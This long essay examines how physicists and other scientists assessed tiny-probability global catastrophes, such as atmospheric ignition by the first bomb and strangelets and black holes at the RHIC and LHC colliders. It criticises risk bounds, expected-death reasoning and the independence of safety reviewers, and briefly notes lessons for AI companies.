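# How scientists have settled disputes over unlikely catastrophes, and what AI companies can take from them

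## The disputes and how to judge a decision about a remote catastrophe

Scientists have disagreed several times about whether their own work might cause a catastrophe. The probability was usually small, sometimes far below one in a million, but the potential harm was very large, in some cases the death of everyone on Earth. Such an unlikely but very harmful outcome is called a tail risk. Physicists, biologists, climate scientists and astronomers have each had to decide whether to proceed despite one. They used technical safety reviews, voluntary halts, withheld funding, review boards, project committees and rules about consultation. AI companies now face similar decisions, but the claimed probabilities of disaster are much higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public debate, describes them as "very far from tiny".

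### The disputes

Particle colliders smash protons or atomic nuclei together at very high energies. Critics asked whether a collision could create a black hole or a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would consume the planet. They raised the question before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven, near New York, and again before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists at the laboratories replied that similar collisions happen in nature without harm. A few outsiders disputed the physics, or accepted it but disputed that the remaining risk was small enough, and the laboratories had to decide whether to switch on.

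In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread among people. Others thought the danger was fanciful and saw the proposed restrictions as a threat to their research. They had to decide whether to stop the experiments, and under what conditions to resume them. Biologists now face a related choice over mirror life, cells built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize such cells.

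In these disputes, gain-of-function research means work that may make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. It became publicly controversial in 2011, when news spread that two laboratories had modified bird flu viruses to pass through the air between ferrets. Supporters expected the work to improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that a laboratory accident would start the kind of pandemic it was meant to prevent. Here the main decision fell to governments, which paid for much of the research.

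Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from Earth to cool it, for example with particles in the stratosphere. Researchers proposed small outdoor trials, and someone had to decide whether one research team could launch one balloon. Hardly anyone thought that a trial would hurt anybody. Opponents objected that trials might lead to deployment on a scale that shifts rainfall, or to a weaker effort to cut emissions.

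Another dispute concerns messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), the deliberate sending of signals to possible civilizations elsewhere. Williams (2026) writes in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part I* that such efforts have run alongside the scientific search for alien signals for as long as that search has existed. Critics fear drawing the attention of a more powerful civilization. Supporters answer that Earth already leaks radio signals and that contact could be very valuable. The open question is who, if anyone, may transmit on behalf of everyone else.

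### Why testing and peer review do not settle them

People usually learn how dangerous a technology is by trying it and counting the failures. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg showed that this is impractical for very rare accidents. Suppose engineers calculate that a reactor will have a catastrophic accident once in ten million years of operation. Testing that figure directly would mean building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Engineers can instead combine the known failure rates of the parts, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way the reactor might fail. Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot in practice answer. His reactor was an easy case, because a country can survive a reactor accident and learn from it.

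Peer review does not fill the gap. Reviewers judge whether an argument is good enough to publish, and good reviewers still miss mistakes far more often than once in a million papers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The evidence can also be circular. Johnson (2017), a legal scholar, gives an example in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a study of how courts might handle such cases. CERN at one stage relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which small black holes should evaporate, to show that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and the collider was one of the places where physicists might do so.

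Reviewers who are both qualified and disinterested are hard to find. A person who understands a new experiment well enough to find a flaw in its safety case has very often spent a career hoping to see it run. Outsiders don't have that stake in the experiment, but they frequently lack the knowledge to review it. CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, and Johnson describes the other half as an extended network of friends and acquaintances. The safety group that CERN set up in 2007 had five members, all from its theory division. This does not mean they were wrong, and Johnson does not claim that the collider was dangerous.

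### Expected deaths, and the difference between a bound and an estimate

One way to compare a tiny chance of an enormous harm with more familiar dangers is to multiply the probability of the catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. The product is the number of expected deaths. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, applied this to a paper on the Brookhaven collider which argued that the probability of destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life. The world then held about 6 billion people:

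0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

The Brookhaven paper had called 2 in 100 million a safe and stringent limit on the chance of killing everyone. With 6 billion people, that chance amounts to 120 expected deaths, and with today's 8 billion it amounts to 160. Kent asked his readers to imagine an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, say through radiation, and doubted that any government would authorize it. If people are averse to risk, and if losing everyone is at least as bad per person as losing one, then a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is no better than those 120 certain deaths.

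Not everyone accepts multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths. The head of CERN's own panel called it "absurd" when *New Scientist* asked him. A more serious objection is that expected deaths measure only the harm. A virologist who believes an experiment will lead to a vaccine can claim expected lives saved, and the same arithmetic has to count them. Kent grants this in part, but observes that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible. Expected deaths also leave out the people who would never be born, and Kent roughly estimates that including them would make the loss about ten million times larger.

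Others object that nobody knows the probabilities, which is often true. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested estimates based on expert judgment, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is also an option.

The figure of 2 in 100 million was a risk bound, meaning that the probability was argued to be no higher than that. A risk estimate is a best guess at the probability itself. The argument was that if the danger were greater than a certain size, astronomers should have seen its effects in the sky, and they had not. This kind of argument can set an upper limit on the risk, but the true risk could be anywhere below that limit, including zero. The 120 expected deaths are therefore also an upper limit, and a critic who says the collider "will kill 120 people on average" has misread the result.

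Proponents make the opposite mistake when they treat any small bound as reassurance. Kent proposes asking whether we would be content to go ahead if we knew that the true risk was equal to the bound. If not, the bound is not enough on its own, though it may still help alongside other arguments. Publishing a bound also creates a problem for scientists, because the public tends to read it as an estimate. Johnson argues that this gives them a reason to avoid numbers altogether, and that CERN did so after the argument over Brookhaven's numbers.

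### Three kinds of dispute

In the collider and pathogen disputes, the experiment itself might cause the catastrophe, so reviewers can study the experiment. They can calculate what it might produce, look for natural events that resemble it, and, for pathogens, examine the containment and the record of past laboratory accidents.

A geoengineering trial is different because the experiment is harmless and people worry about where it leads. A review that finds the balloon safe doesn't settle the main disagreement, which is about what governments and companies will do years later with the knowledge or the precedent. Calculations about particles can't predict that, and Weinberg listed the prediction of unique political events among the things that social science may never do well.

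The effects of METI cannot be seen for decades or longer. A signal sent to a star 12 light-years away cannot get a reply for 24 years, and most stars are much farther away. The sender cannot recall the message or run a small trial first and watch the result, and may well die before there is any evidence to review.

Some work belongs under more than one of these headings. A modified virus might escape, and the published recipe might also help someone else make it. An AI company can face both risks if a model it is testing could do harm itself and a harmless model could speed up work on a dangerous one.

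### Why a clean record proves so little

The colliders ran without destroying the Earth. The people who approved them may have decided well, but the planet's survival is almost no evidence that they did.

A reviewer might think an experiment's risk is equally likely to be one in a million, as its sponsors claim, or one in a thousand. With 8 billion people at stake, the sponsors' figure means 8,000 expected deaths and the other means 8 million. If the experiment goes ahead and nothing happens, the reviewer's confidence in the sponsors' figure should rise only from 50 percent to about 50.02 percent, because a safe run was 99.9999 percent likely under their figure and 99.9 percent likely under the other. It would take about three million uneventful runs to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below one in a million. And if the feared event would kill everyone,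 any reviewer alive to check the record will find no catastrophe in it, whatever the risk was.

The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, shows the same error at a much higher level of risk. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. If the engineers were right, 24 safe flights in a row still had a 79 percent chance of happening, so the record was little help in choosing between the two estimates. Yet officials repeatedly cited earlier successes as grounds for flying again. Near misses can be more informative than quiet years, and on earlier flights hot gas had damaged the rubber seals, which Feynman called a clue that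 something was wrong.

People tend to judge decisions by their results. In five experiments reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with how each had turned out. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, so the result should have made no difference, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows nothing else about a decision may reasonably suspect, after a disaster, that it was a bad one. For tail risks, a catastrophe would be strong evidence against the people who had put its chance at one in a million, but its absence is almost no evidence in their favor.

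### The tests of a credible decision

That leaves the way people reached the decision, and what happened to their reasoning afterward. Call a decision credible if it passes six tests.

1. The assessors have no stake. They neither gain nor lose from the work going ahead. Kent asked for this after the Brookhaven dispute, and it is the hardest of the six to meet in a small field.

2. Someone states the standard of acceptable risk in advance. Otherwise those in charge can pick a standard that the result happens to satisfy, and the choice is wide. People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed accepting any risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent calculated that consistency with British rules on nuclear waste would require a risk far below one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, or one in 10<sup>22</sup> if future generations count. These standards differ by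 a factor of ten trillion.

3. The decision makers answer the strongest objections, in public, and not merely the easy ones. Weinberg favored formal hearings with cross-examination for trans-scientific questions. He also reported a lawyer's warning that the public's representatives at such hearings usually know less than the applicant does, so critics may need technical help before their objections reach full strength.

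4. Those whom the decision binds comply with it. This includes people who disagreed, and it raises the awkward matter of people whom the decision never covered.

5. The reasoning survives later scrutiny. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole; two teams of theorists undercut it in 2001. The world came to no harm, and the assurance failed the test all the same.

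6. There is a way to reopen the matter. When the authors of Brookhaven's safety report withdrew its comforting description of the risk, Kent knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek fresh authorization on the revised version.

The criteria of compliance and reopening have counterparts in health policy. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed in 1997 that a fair decision about rationing medical care needs four things: public reasons, reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, a route of appeal, and enforcement. Dupras, Dubé and colleagues argued in *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* (2024) for applying the same conditions to research. These conditions concern fairness, and a committee could meet all four and still get the physics wrong, so the list above also includes whether the reasoning held up.

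Broader support comes from research on why governments and others use some expert advice and ignore the rest. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examined water management, crop research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. It described advice as salient if it is relevant to the choice somebody has to make, credible if it seems technically adequate, and legitimate if the process seems fair and takes account of the people affected. (Credibility here is narrower than the credibility of a decision, which needs all three qualities.) Advice that fell short on any one tended to have little influence, however well it did on the others. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a version of the work in a leading scientific journal, reached the same conclusion, and *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings, reports that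 more than 30 case studies support it.

These studies examined influence, and influential advice can be mistaken. They also come from fields where people eventually learn whether the advice was right. A farmer can see within a season whether a drought forecast was correct, and Cash and colleagues note that trust in forecasters changes with such results. Without results, people who cannot follow the technical argument have to judge it by who took part, how they worked and whether the organization has been right before.

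Improving one of these qualities can also weaken another. Experts who isolate themselves from politics may gain credibility but end up answering a question that nobody needs to decide. Including more of the people affected can make the process fairer, but it can also lead others to suspect that politics has tainted the science. A laboratory director choosing a safety panel faces this problem, because a physicist on staff already knows the machine, while one with no stake in it may need a year to learn how it works.

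## Calculating whether the catastrophe is possible: the first atomic bomb and particle colliders

In a technical safety review, experts try to show that a feared event cannot happen, or that it would already have happened somewhere if it could. They write out the physical steps by which the experiment would cause the disaster, and look for one that well-tested physics forbids. Where they do not know a quantity, they can assume the value most favorable to disaster and check whether any step is still impossible. They can also look for a place in nature where something similar has gone on for a long time without disaster. Physicists have left the fullest record of such reviews, starting with the first atomic bomb.

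### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on early plans for the bomb, asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the bomb made nitrogen nuclei hot enough, pairs of them might fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who went on to head the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, dismissed the idea at once. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation anyway, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it up in a report dated August 1946, by which time the United States had exploded five bombs.

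The three men compared how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast the electrons in it would radiate energy away. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out. They made what they called extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, which probably overstated the gains by a wide margin, and the losses were still larger. But the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, and they found it disquieting that it was only about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces a summary in which they added that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy through Compton scattering, in which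 they pass it to light.

The safety factor of 1.6, which would be alarming as a best estimate, came from assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The true margin was larger, but the physicists could not say how much larger because nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also wrote that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was weak.

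The report gives no probability. The figure people usually quote comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. By her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe thought the figure was an invention. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it, because comparing energy gains with energy losses produces a ratio, not a probability. If Compton did set such a limit, he at least stated an acceptable risk in advance, which the collider reviewers never did. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, his limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

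### The Brookhaven review

The dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, asking about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply by the theorist Frank Wilczek. Wilczek brought up another possibility, a "strangelet", and compared it to ice-9, a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. The *Sunday Times* of London then ran a story under the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to collect the arguments on safety into a single report.

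The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 1999), covers three scenarios. For black holes, the panel calculated how strong gravity would be in a collision, on a scale where 1 means strong enough to form a black hole. Even assuming that all the collision's energy was squeezed into the smallest possible region, they got 10<sup>-22</sup>. A similar calculation for quantum effects of gravity gave 10<sup>-34</sup>, and they called values anywhere near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001, theorists undercut this assurance with models in which space has extra dimensions.

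In the second scenario, empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, and a violent collision tips it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had examined this in 1983 by counting natural collisions. Cosmic rays, which are mostly atomic nuclei flying through space, have collided with each other at comparable energies about 10<sup>47</sup> times in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. Dividing one by the other gives a bound of 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup> if only nuclei as heavy as gold count. (The argument has a flaw, since nobody would be alive to observe the opposite result.)

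The panel spent most of its effort on strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, and theorists could not rule out that such matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei. For a strangelet from RHIC to be dangerous, four things would have to be true:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk without enormous pressure to hold it together. Nobody has found any, and the panel thought this unlikely but not impossible.
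2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second. Surface effects should make small lumps fall apart much sooner.
3. A collision between gold nuclei can make such a lump.
4. The lump's preferred electric charge is negative. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and sit there like an ordinary atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat.

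The panel knew of nothing certain to stop this growth once it had started. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) described the possible outcome as a ball of strange matter about 100 meters in radius, with roughly the mass of the Earth, and an explosion like a supernova.

Safety therefore depended on at least one of the four conditions being false. For the third, the panel made a numerical estimate from earlier experiments. Those experiments suggested that each proton or neutron added to a clump in a collision makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and that each strange quark makes it about 5 times rarer again. A dangerous strangelet might have the mass of 20 protons and neutrons and contain 22 strange quarks. Starting from a clump of two, which collisions produce easily, the chance per collision is

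0.02<sup>18</sup> × 0.2<sup>22</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-46</sup>,

or about 2 × 10<sup>-35</sup> over RHIC's life. Strangelets are also cold objects and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. The panel expected production to be even less likely at RHIC than at older, weaker machines, where searches had found nothing. But the figure of 10<sup>-46</sup> extends a trend from light nuclei far beyond anything that anyone has measured. That is a good reason to want a second argument that does not depend on it.

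### The cosmic-ray argument, step by step

The Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy nuclei from space directly strike its surface, which contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that fast iron nuclei hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 60 billion times a second, or about 10<sup>28</sup> times over 5 billion years. If a single collision had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be strange matter. It is not, so the chance per collision cannot be much greater than 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>. Multiplying this limit by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives an upper bound on the collider's risk.

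The strength of the bound depends on which lunar collisions are similar enough to RHIC's to count. Most of those 10<sup>28</sup> collisions were at the lower energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and RHIC would collide gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. The products also move at different speeds. When two equal beams meet head-on, some of the debris may end up almost still. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris flies forward at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet in it would probably hit other nuclei and break up before it could stop. The panel made a best guess about the speeds and reduced its lunar counts by a factor of a million.

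| Lunar collisions accepted as comparable | Number in 5 billion years | Number after allowing for break-up | Bound on the chance of disaster over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
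| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1 (no bound at all) |

The panel favored the top row because it believed that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron would work nearly as well as gold. The Moon provides no evidence if only collisions exactly like RHIC's count. All four rows also depend on the guess about speeds. If dangerous strangelets emerge only from the slow middle of a collision, they would survive at RHIC but not on the Moon.

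### Exploding stars and the slow strangelet

Dar and colleagues tried to close this loophole. They assumed that collisions make only slow strangelets, only from the heaviest nuclei and only at RHIC's energy or above, then looked for natural collisions that met these conditions. They found them in cosmic rays that happen to meet almost head-on in space with nearly equal energies. Such encounters are rare, but space is so large that they add up, and any strangelets they produced would be slow enough to survive.

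Let *p* be the chance that one collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Over 10 billion years, such encounters would leave about 10<sup>-41</sup> *p* strangelets in each cubic centimeter of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10<sup>57</sup> cubic centimeters of gas, so it would contain about 10<sup>16</sup> *p* of them. A contaminated star would turn into strange matter and probably look like a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, the number destroyed each year would be

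25 billion × 10<sup>16</sup> *p* ÷ 10 billion years = 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> *p*.

Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argued that they could not have overlooked another kind of supernova half as common. That allows at most 0.0025 destroyed stars a year per galaxy, so *p* must be below 10<sup>-19</sup>. RHIC would make about 20 billion collisions a year, which puts the chance of catastrophe over ten years below 2 in 100 million. Kent converted this bound into 120 expected deaths.

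Dar and colleagues instead said that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. The wording is unfortunate, because the same arithmetic allows for up to one expected destruction of the Earth over that period.

Their argument also had a gap, and Jaffe and colleagues credit Wagner and Kent with correspondence about it. Suppose a strangelet lives longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. In space it would decay harmlessly before any star swept it up, but at RHIC it would have time to stop and start growing. The lunar argument doesn't have this problem, because a strangelet on the Moon would have just as much time as one at RHIC. For both arguments to fail, dangerous strangelets would have to emerge only at low speed and decay within a few million years.

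The panel called the assumption about speed "bizarre" and the one about decay highly contrived. But it admitted that observation alone no longer gave a completely satisfactory limit, and it based its conclusion on the theoretical case against the four conditions. It reasonably pointed out that finding a flaw in a bound does not make the disaster more likely. The panel declined to say what probability would have been acceptable, so a reader cannot tell what result would have led it to advise against starting the machine.

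### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 2003 a group commissioned by CERN's management found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The management later asked a second group to update the work, and that group's report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, appeared in 2008.

The cosmic-ray argument against strangelets was weaker for the LHC, which would collide heavy nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, because cosmic rays of that energy are much scarcer. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller at the LHC, which raises the upper bound on the risk from ten years of running to roughly 1 in 1,000. They recommended either improving the star argument or relying more on the physics of the collisions. Ellis and colleagues could do the latter because RHIC had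 been running for years, and its data supported two of the 1999 panel's assumptions. The mix of particles RHIC produced matched what theory predicts for matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass, fitted the same description as those between gold nuclei, and the speeds of the products were spread at least as widely as the panel had assumed.

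For black holes, Ellis and colleagues again started from cosmic rays. A ray must carry about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts to match an LHC collision. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> such rays have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programs. The Sun has received the equivalent of a billion programs. The problem of speed also applies here, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

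Ellis and colleagues relied on a long calculation by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. It has several layers, and at each one after the first, Giddings and Mangano suppose that the previous layer has failed.

The LHC can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at tiny distances, which most physicists think unlikely. If it does make them, they should decay through Hawking radiation in about 10<sup>-27</sup> seconds. More generally, under quantum mechanics, if quarks can combine to form a black hole, it should also be able to turn back into ordinary particles.

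If black holes made in a collider did not decay, most would still begin with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Charged objects slow down in matter. The Earth could stop a charged black hole with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (the LHC's maximum is 14 TeV), and the Sun could stop far heavier ones. Since both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, charged black holes must be harmless. This argument does not cover neutral black holes. A black hole could lose its charge, but that process is closely related to Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which only one of the two occurs.

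A neutral black hole trapped in the Earth would start far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and how fast it grew would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometers, the black hole would take longer than the remaining life of the Sun to do any damage. With eight or more dimensions (counting time as one), it would take around 100 billion years. With six it might take only tens of thousands of years, and with five even less time.

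For those faster cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into the size of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. The argument requires one with a fairly weak magnetic field, because a strong field drains energy from incoming cosmic rays. The least favorable assumption is that all those rays are iron nuclei, because the energy of each is then split among 56 particles. Even then, more than 5,000 black holes would collect in such a star within 10 million years. They would consume it within 80 million years in the slowest relevant case, and far sooner with five or six dimensions. Astronomers know of suitable white dwarfs between 100 million and 2.5 billion years old, and Giddings and Mangano list eight.

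This argument covers every case in which gravity returns to normal beyond about 1.5 nanometers, so it overlaps with the slow-growth argument by a wide margin. They also calculated that a black hole would take about 19,000 times longer to consume the Earth than to consume a white dwarf. A white dwarf that has lasted 100 million years therefore implies that the Earth would last about 2 trillion years.

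Neutron stars, which are denser still, are another check. Their magnetic fields block most cosmic rays, so the argument has to rely on black holes made when rays hit a companion star, or on neutrinos, which the fields don't deflect because they have no charge. Giddings and Mangano thought the result strong but not certain, because it depended on what the most energetic cosmic rays consist of and on neutrinos that nobody had yet detected.

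They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, points out that the first statement leaves room for an insignificant risk and the second does not. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then went further, writing in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* of irrefutable data "excluding any possibility" of danger from black holes. The stated confidence rose from each document to the next, although the evidence about black holes was the same in all three.

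### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, a month before the LHC's first beam, the physicist Rainer Plaga published an objection, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that radiate normally and vanish, and black holes that do not radiate at all. Plaga proposed an intermediate case, based on a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a black hole radiates very weakly while it is small and more strongly as it grows. Within a few milliseconds it would reach about a kilogram and stop growing, because its radiation would push matter away as fast as gravity pulled it in. It would then give off about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb every second, for longer than the Sun will last.

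The same object would have little effect inside a white dwarf, because it would produce about one ten-thousandth of the energy the star already loses by cooling. If Plaga was right, the survival of white dwarfs was no evidence of safety. He also argued that the lightest black holes, whose behavior no theory reliably predicts, might pass through white dwarfs without stopping.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered Plaga within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. They applied the standard formula for Hawking radiation to a black hole of the radius he had chosen, a ten-thousandth of a millimeter, and got a tenth of a microwatt, lower than his figure by a factor of about 10<sup>23</sup>. They wrote that his model was supposed to suppress the radiation, but he had calculated an enormous increase. They traced the difference to his use of a relation between mass and size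 that holds in ordinary space but not for the object he described.

In a 2009 revision, Plaga replied that he had taken his formula from Casadio and Harms, and that his critics were assuming the theory he questioned. He added that they had not answered his point about the lightest black holes. By then Casadio and colleagues had used their own model to argue against catastrophic growth. Plaga accepted their calculation but not their choice of inputs. He said their conclusion held only if a certain length in the theory was below about 15 micrometers, and experiments had excluded only values above 44 micrometers.

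Giddings and Mangano have the stronger argument about the factor of 10<sup>23</sup>. A black hole that radiates so much more than the standard prediction for its size is inconsistent with a model of suppressed radiation, and naming the source of the formula does not resolve the inconsistency. But Plaga's more general point holds, because an object could badly damage the Earth and leave a white dwarf unharmed. The white dwarfs therefore rule out only black holes that behave roughly as Giddings and Mangano assumed.

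Plaga also suggested precautions that would be useful whether or not his model was right. CERN could raise the collision energy by about a factor of two at a time, instead of jumping to more than five times the previous record. It could analyze more collisions than the planned one in ten million, and program its detectors to halt the machine if they saw signs of a long-lived black hole. Ellis and colleagues had promised a partly similar precaution for strangelets, in which physicists would analyze the first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions early to test the furnace model. For technical reasons, CERN later reduced the first energy step to about 3.5 times the old record.

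### Who sat on the panels

The people who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the air were building bombs, and one of them, Teller, wanted to build much bigger ones. Brookhaven's director chose the four-member panel that assessed the risk from the laboratory's collider, RHIC. One member, Wit Busza, led one of RHIC's four experiments. The US Department of Energy, which had paid for the collider, also funded the research of all four members. Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, which was building the next heavy-ion collider.

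The title page of CERN's 2008 report lists four of its five authors under the laboratory's theory division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, under an institute in Moscow. (Johnson counts all five as members of the division.) Michelangelo Mangano, one of the four, also co-wrote the black-hole paper on which the report relied. His co-author on that paper, Steven Giddings, worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and had been among the theorists who first predicted that the LHC might produce black holes.

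The Scientific Policy Committee was supposed to provide the outside check. CERN (2008) described its 20 members as independent external scientists. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the two documents, and CERN Courier reported that the full committee then approved their conclusion unanimously. But external members could still have an interest in the outcome. The committee's regular job was to advise CERN on its science, and another of the five, Peter Braun-Munzinger, had co-written one of the estimates of strangelet production that the Brookhaven panel used. The committee finished in June, before Plaga's paper appeared, so its endorsement does not cover his objection or the reply, which came from the two people whose work he had criticized.

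None of this shows that the physics was wrong. The Brookhaven panel published the weaknesses in its own observational argument, including one it had discussed with its critics, and anyone with the training can repeat the calculations. A stake in the outcome probably matters more when reviewers have to decide whether an assumption is too contrived to take seriously. Both sets of reviews depended on such judgments, and in each case nearly everyone who made them wanted the collider to run.

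### Larger colliders

The Scientific Policy Committee called the white-dwarf argument "entirely valid for the LHC" but said it would need further work before anyone applied it to colliders of much higher energy. CERN and physicists in China have since proposed machines that would collide protons at around 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collision rises with the square of the collision energy, so matching these machines' collisions would require rays about 50 times more energetic than for the LHC. Such rays are far rarer, and the magnetic fields of white dwarfs weaken them more.

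The committee expected the neutron-star argument to help at these energies once astronomers had confirmed what cosmic rays consist of and measured the neutrinos. The argument works best if the most energetic rays are protons, but the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has found that cosmic rays become heavier toward the highest energies.

Anton Sokolov and Maxim Pshirkov, two Russian physicists, did some of the further work in a 2016 paper on stable black holes at a 100 TeV collider, extending the white-dwarf and neutron-star calculations to the new range. This was a research paper, not a review commissioned by a laboratory. Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, still lists just three papers on black-hole safety, all from 2008, and no laboratory appears to have published a review like that year's for a larger machine. None of these colliders is under construction, so laboratories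 still have time to commission one before the money is spent.

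## How far to trust a very small probability

The collider reviews drew two criticisms that don't depend on the details of strangelets or black holes, so they apply to any organization that publishes a very small probability of catastrophe. Kent argued that the published upper limits on the risk were much too high to accept for a danger to everyone on Earth. Ord and colleagues argued that nobody should rely on a very small probability before asking how likely the reasoning behind it is to be wrong.

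### "A comfortable margin of error"

Jaffe and colleagues published the first version of their Brookhaven report in 1999, with bounds about ten times weaker than in the revised version. When they counted only collisions at RHIC's energy, the Moon's survival limited the chance of disaster over the collider's ten years to 1 in 10,000. When they counted only gold nuclei, at the older accelerator's energy, the limit was 1 in 50,000. They wrote that both cases left "a comfortable margin of error". They also described the bound from exploding stars as 100 million times below the value "required for the safety of RHIC". That value was the chance per collision at which RHIC would make, on average, one dangerous strangelet during its life.

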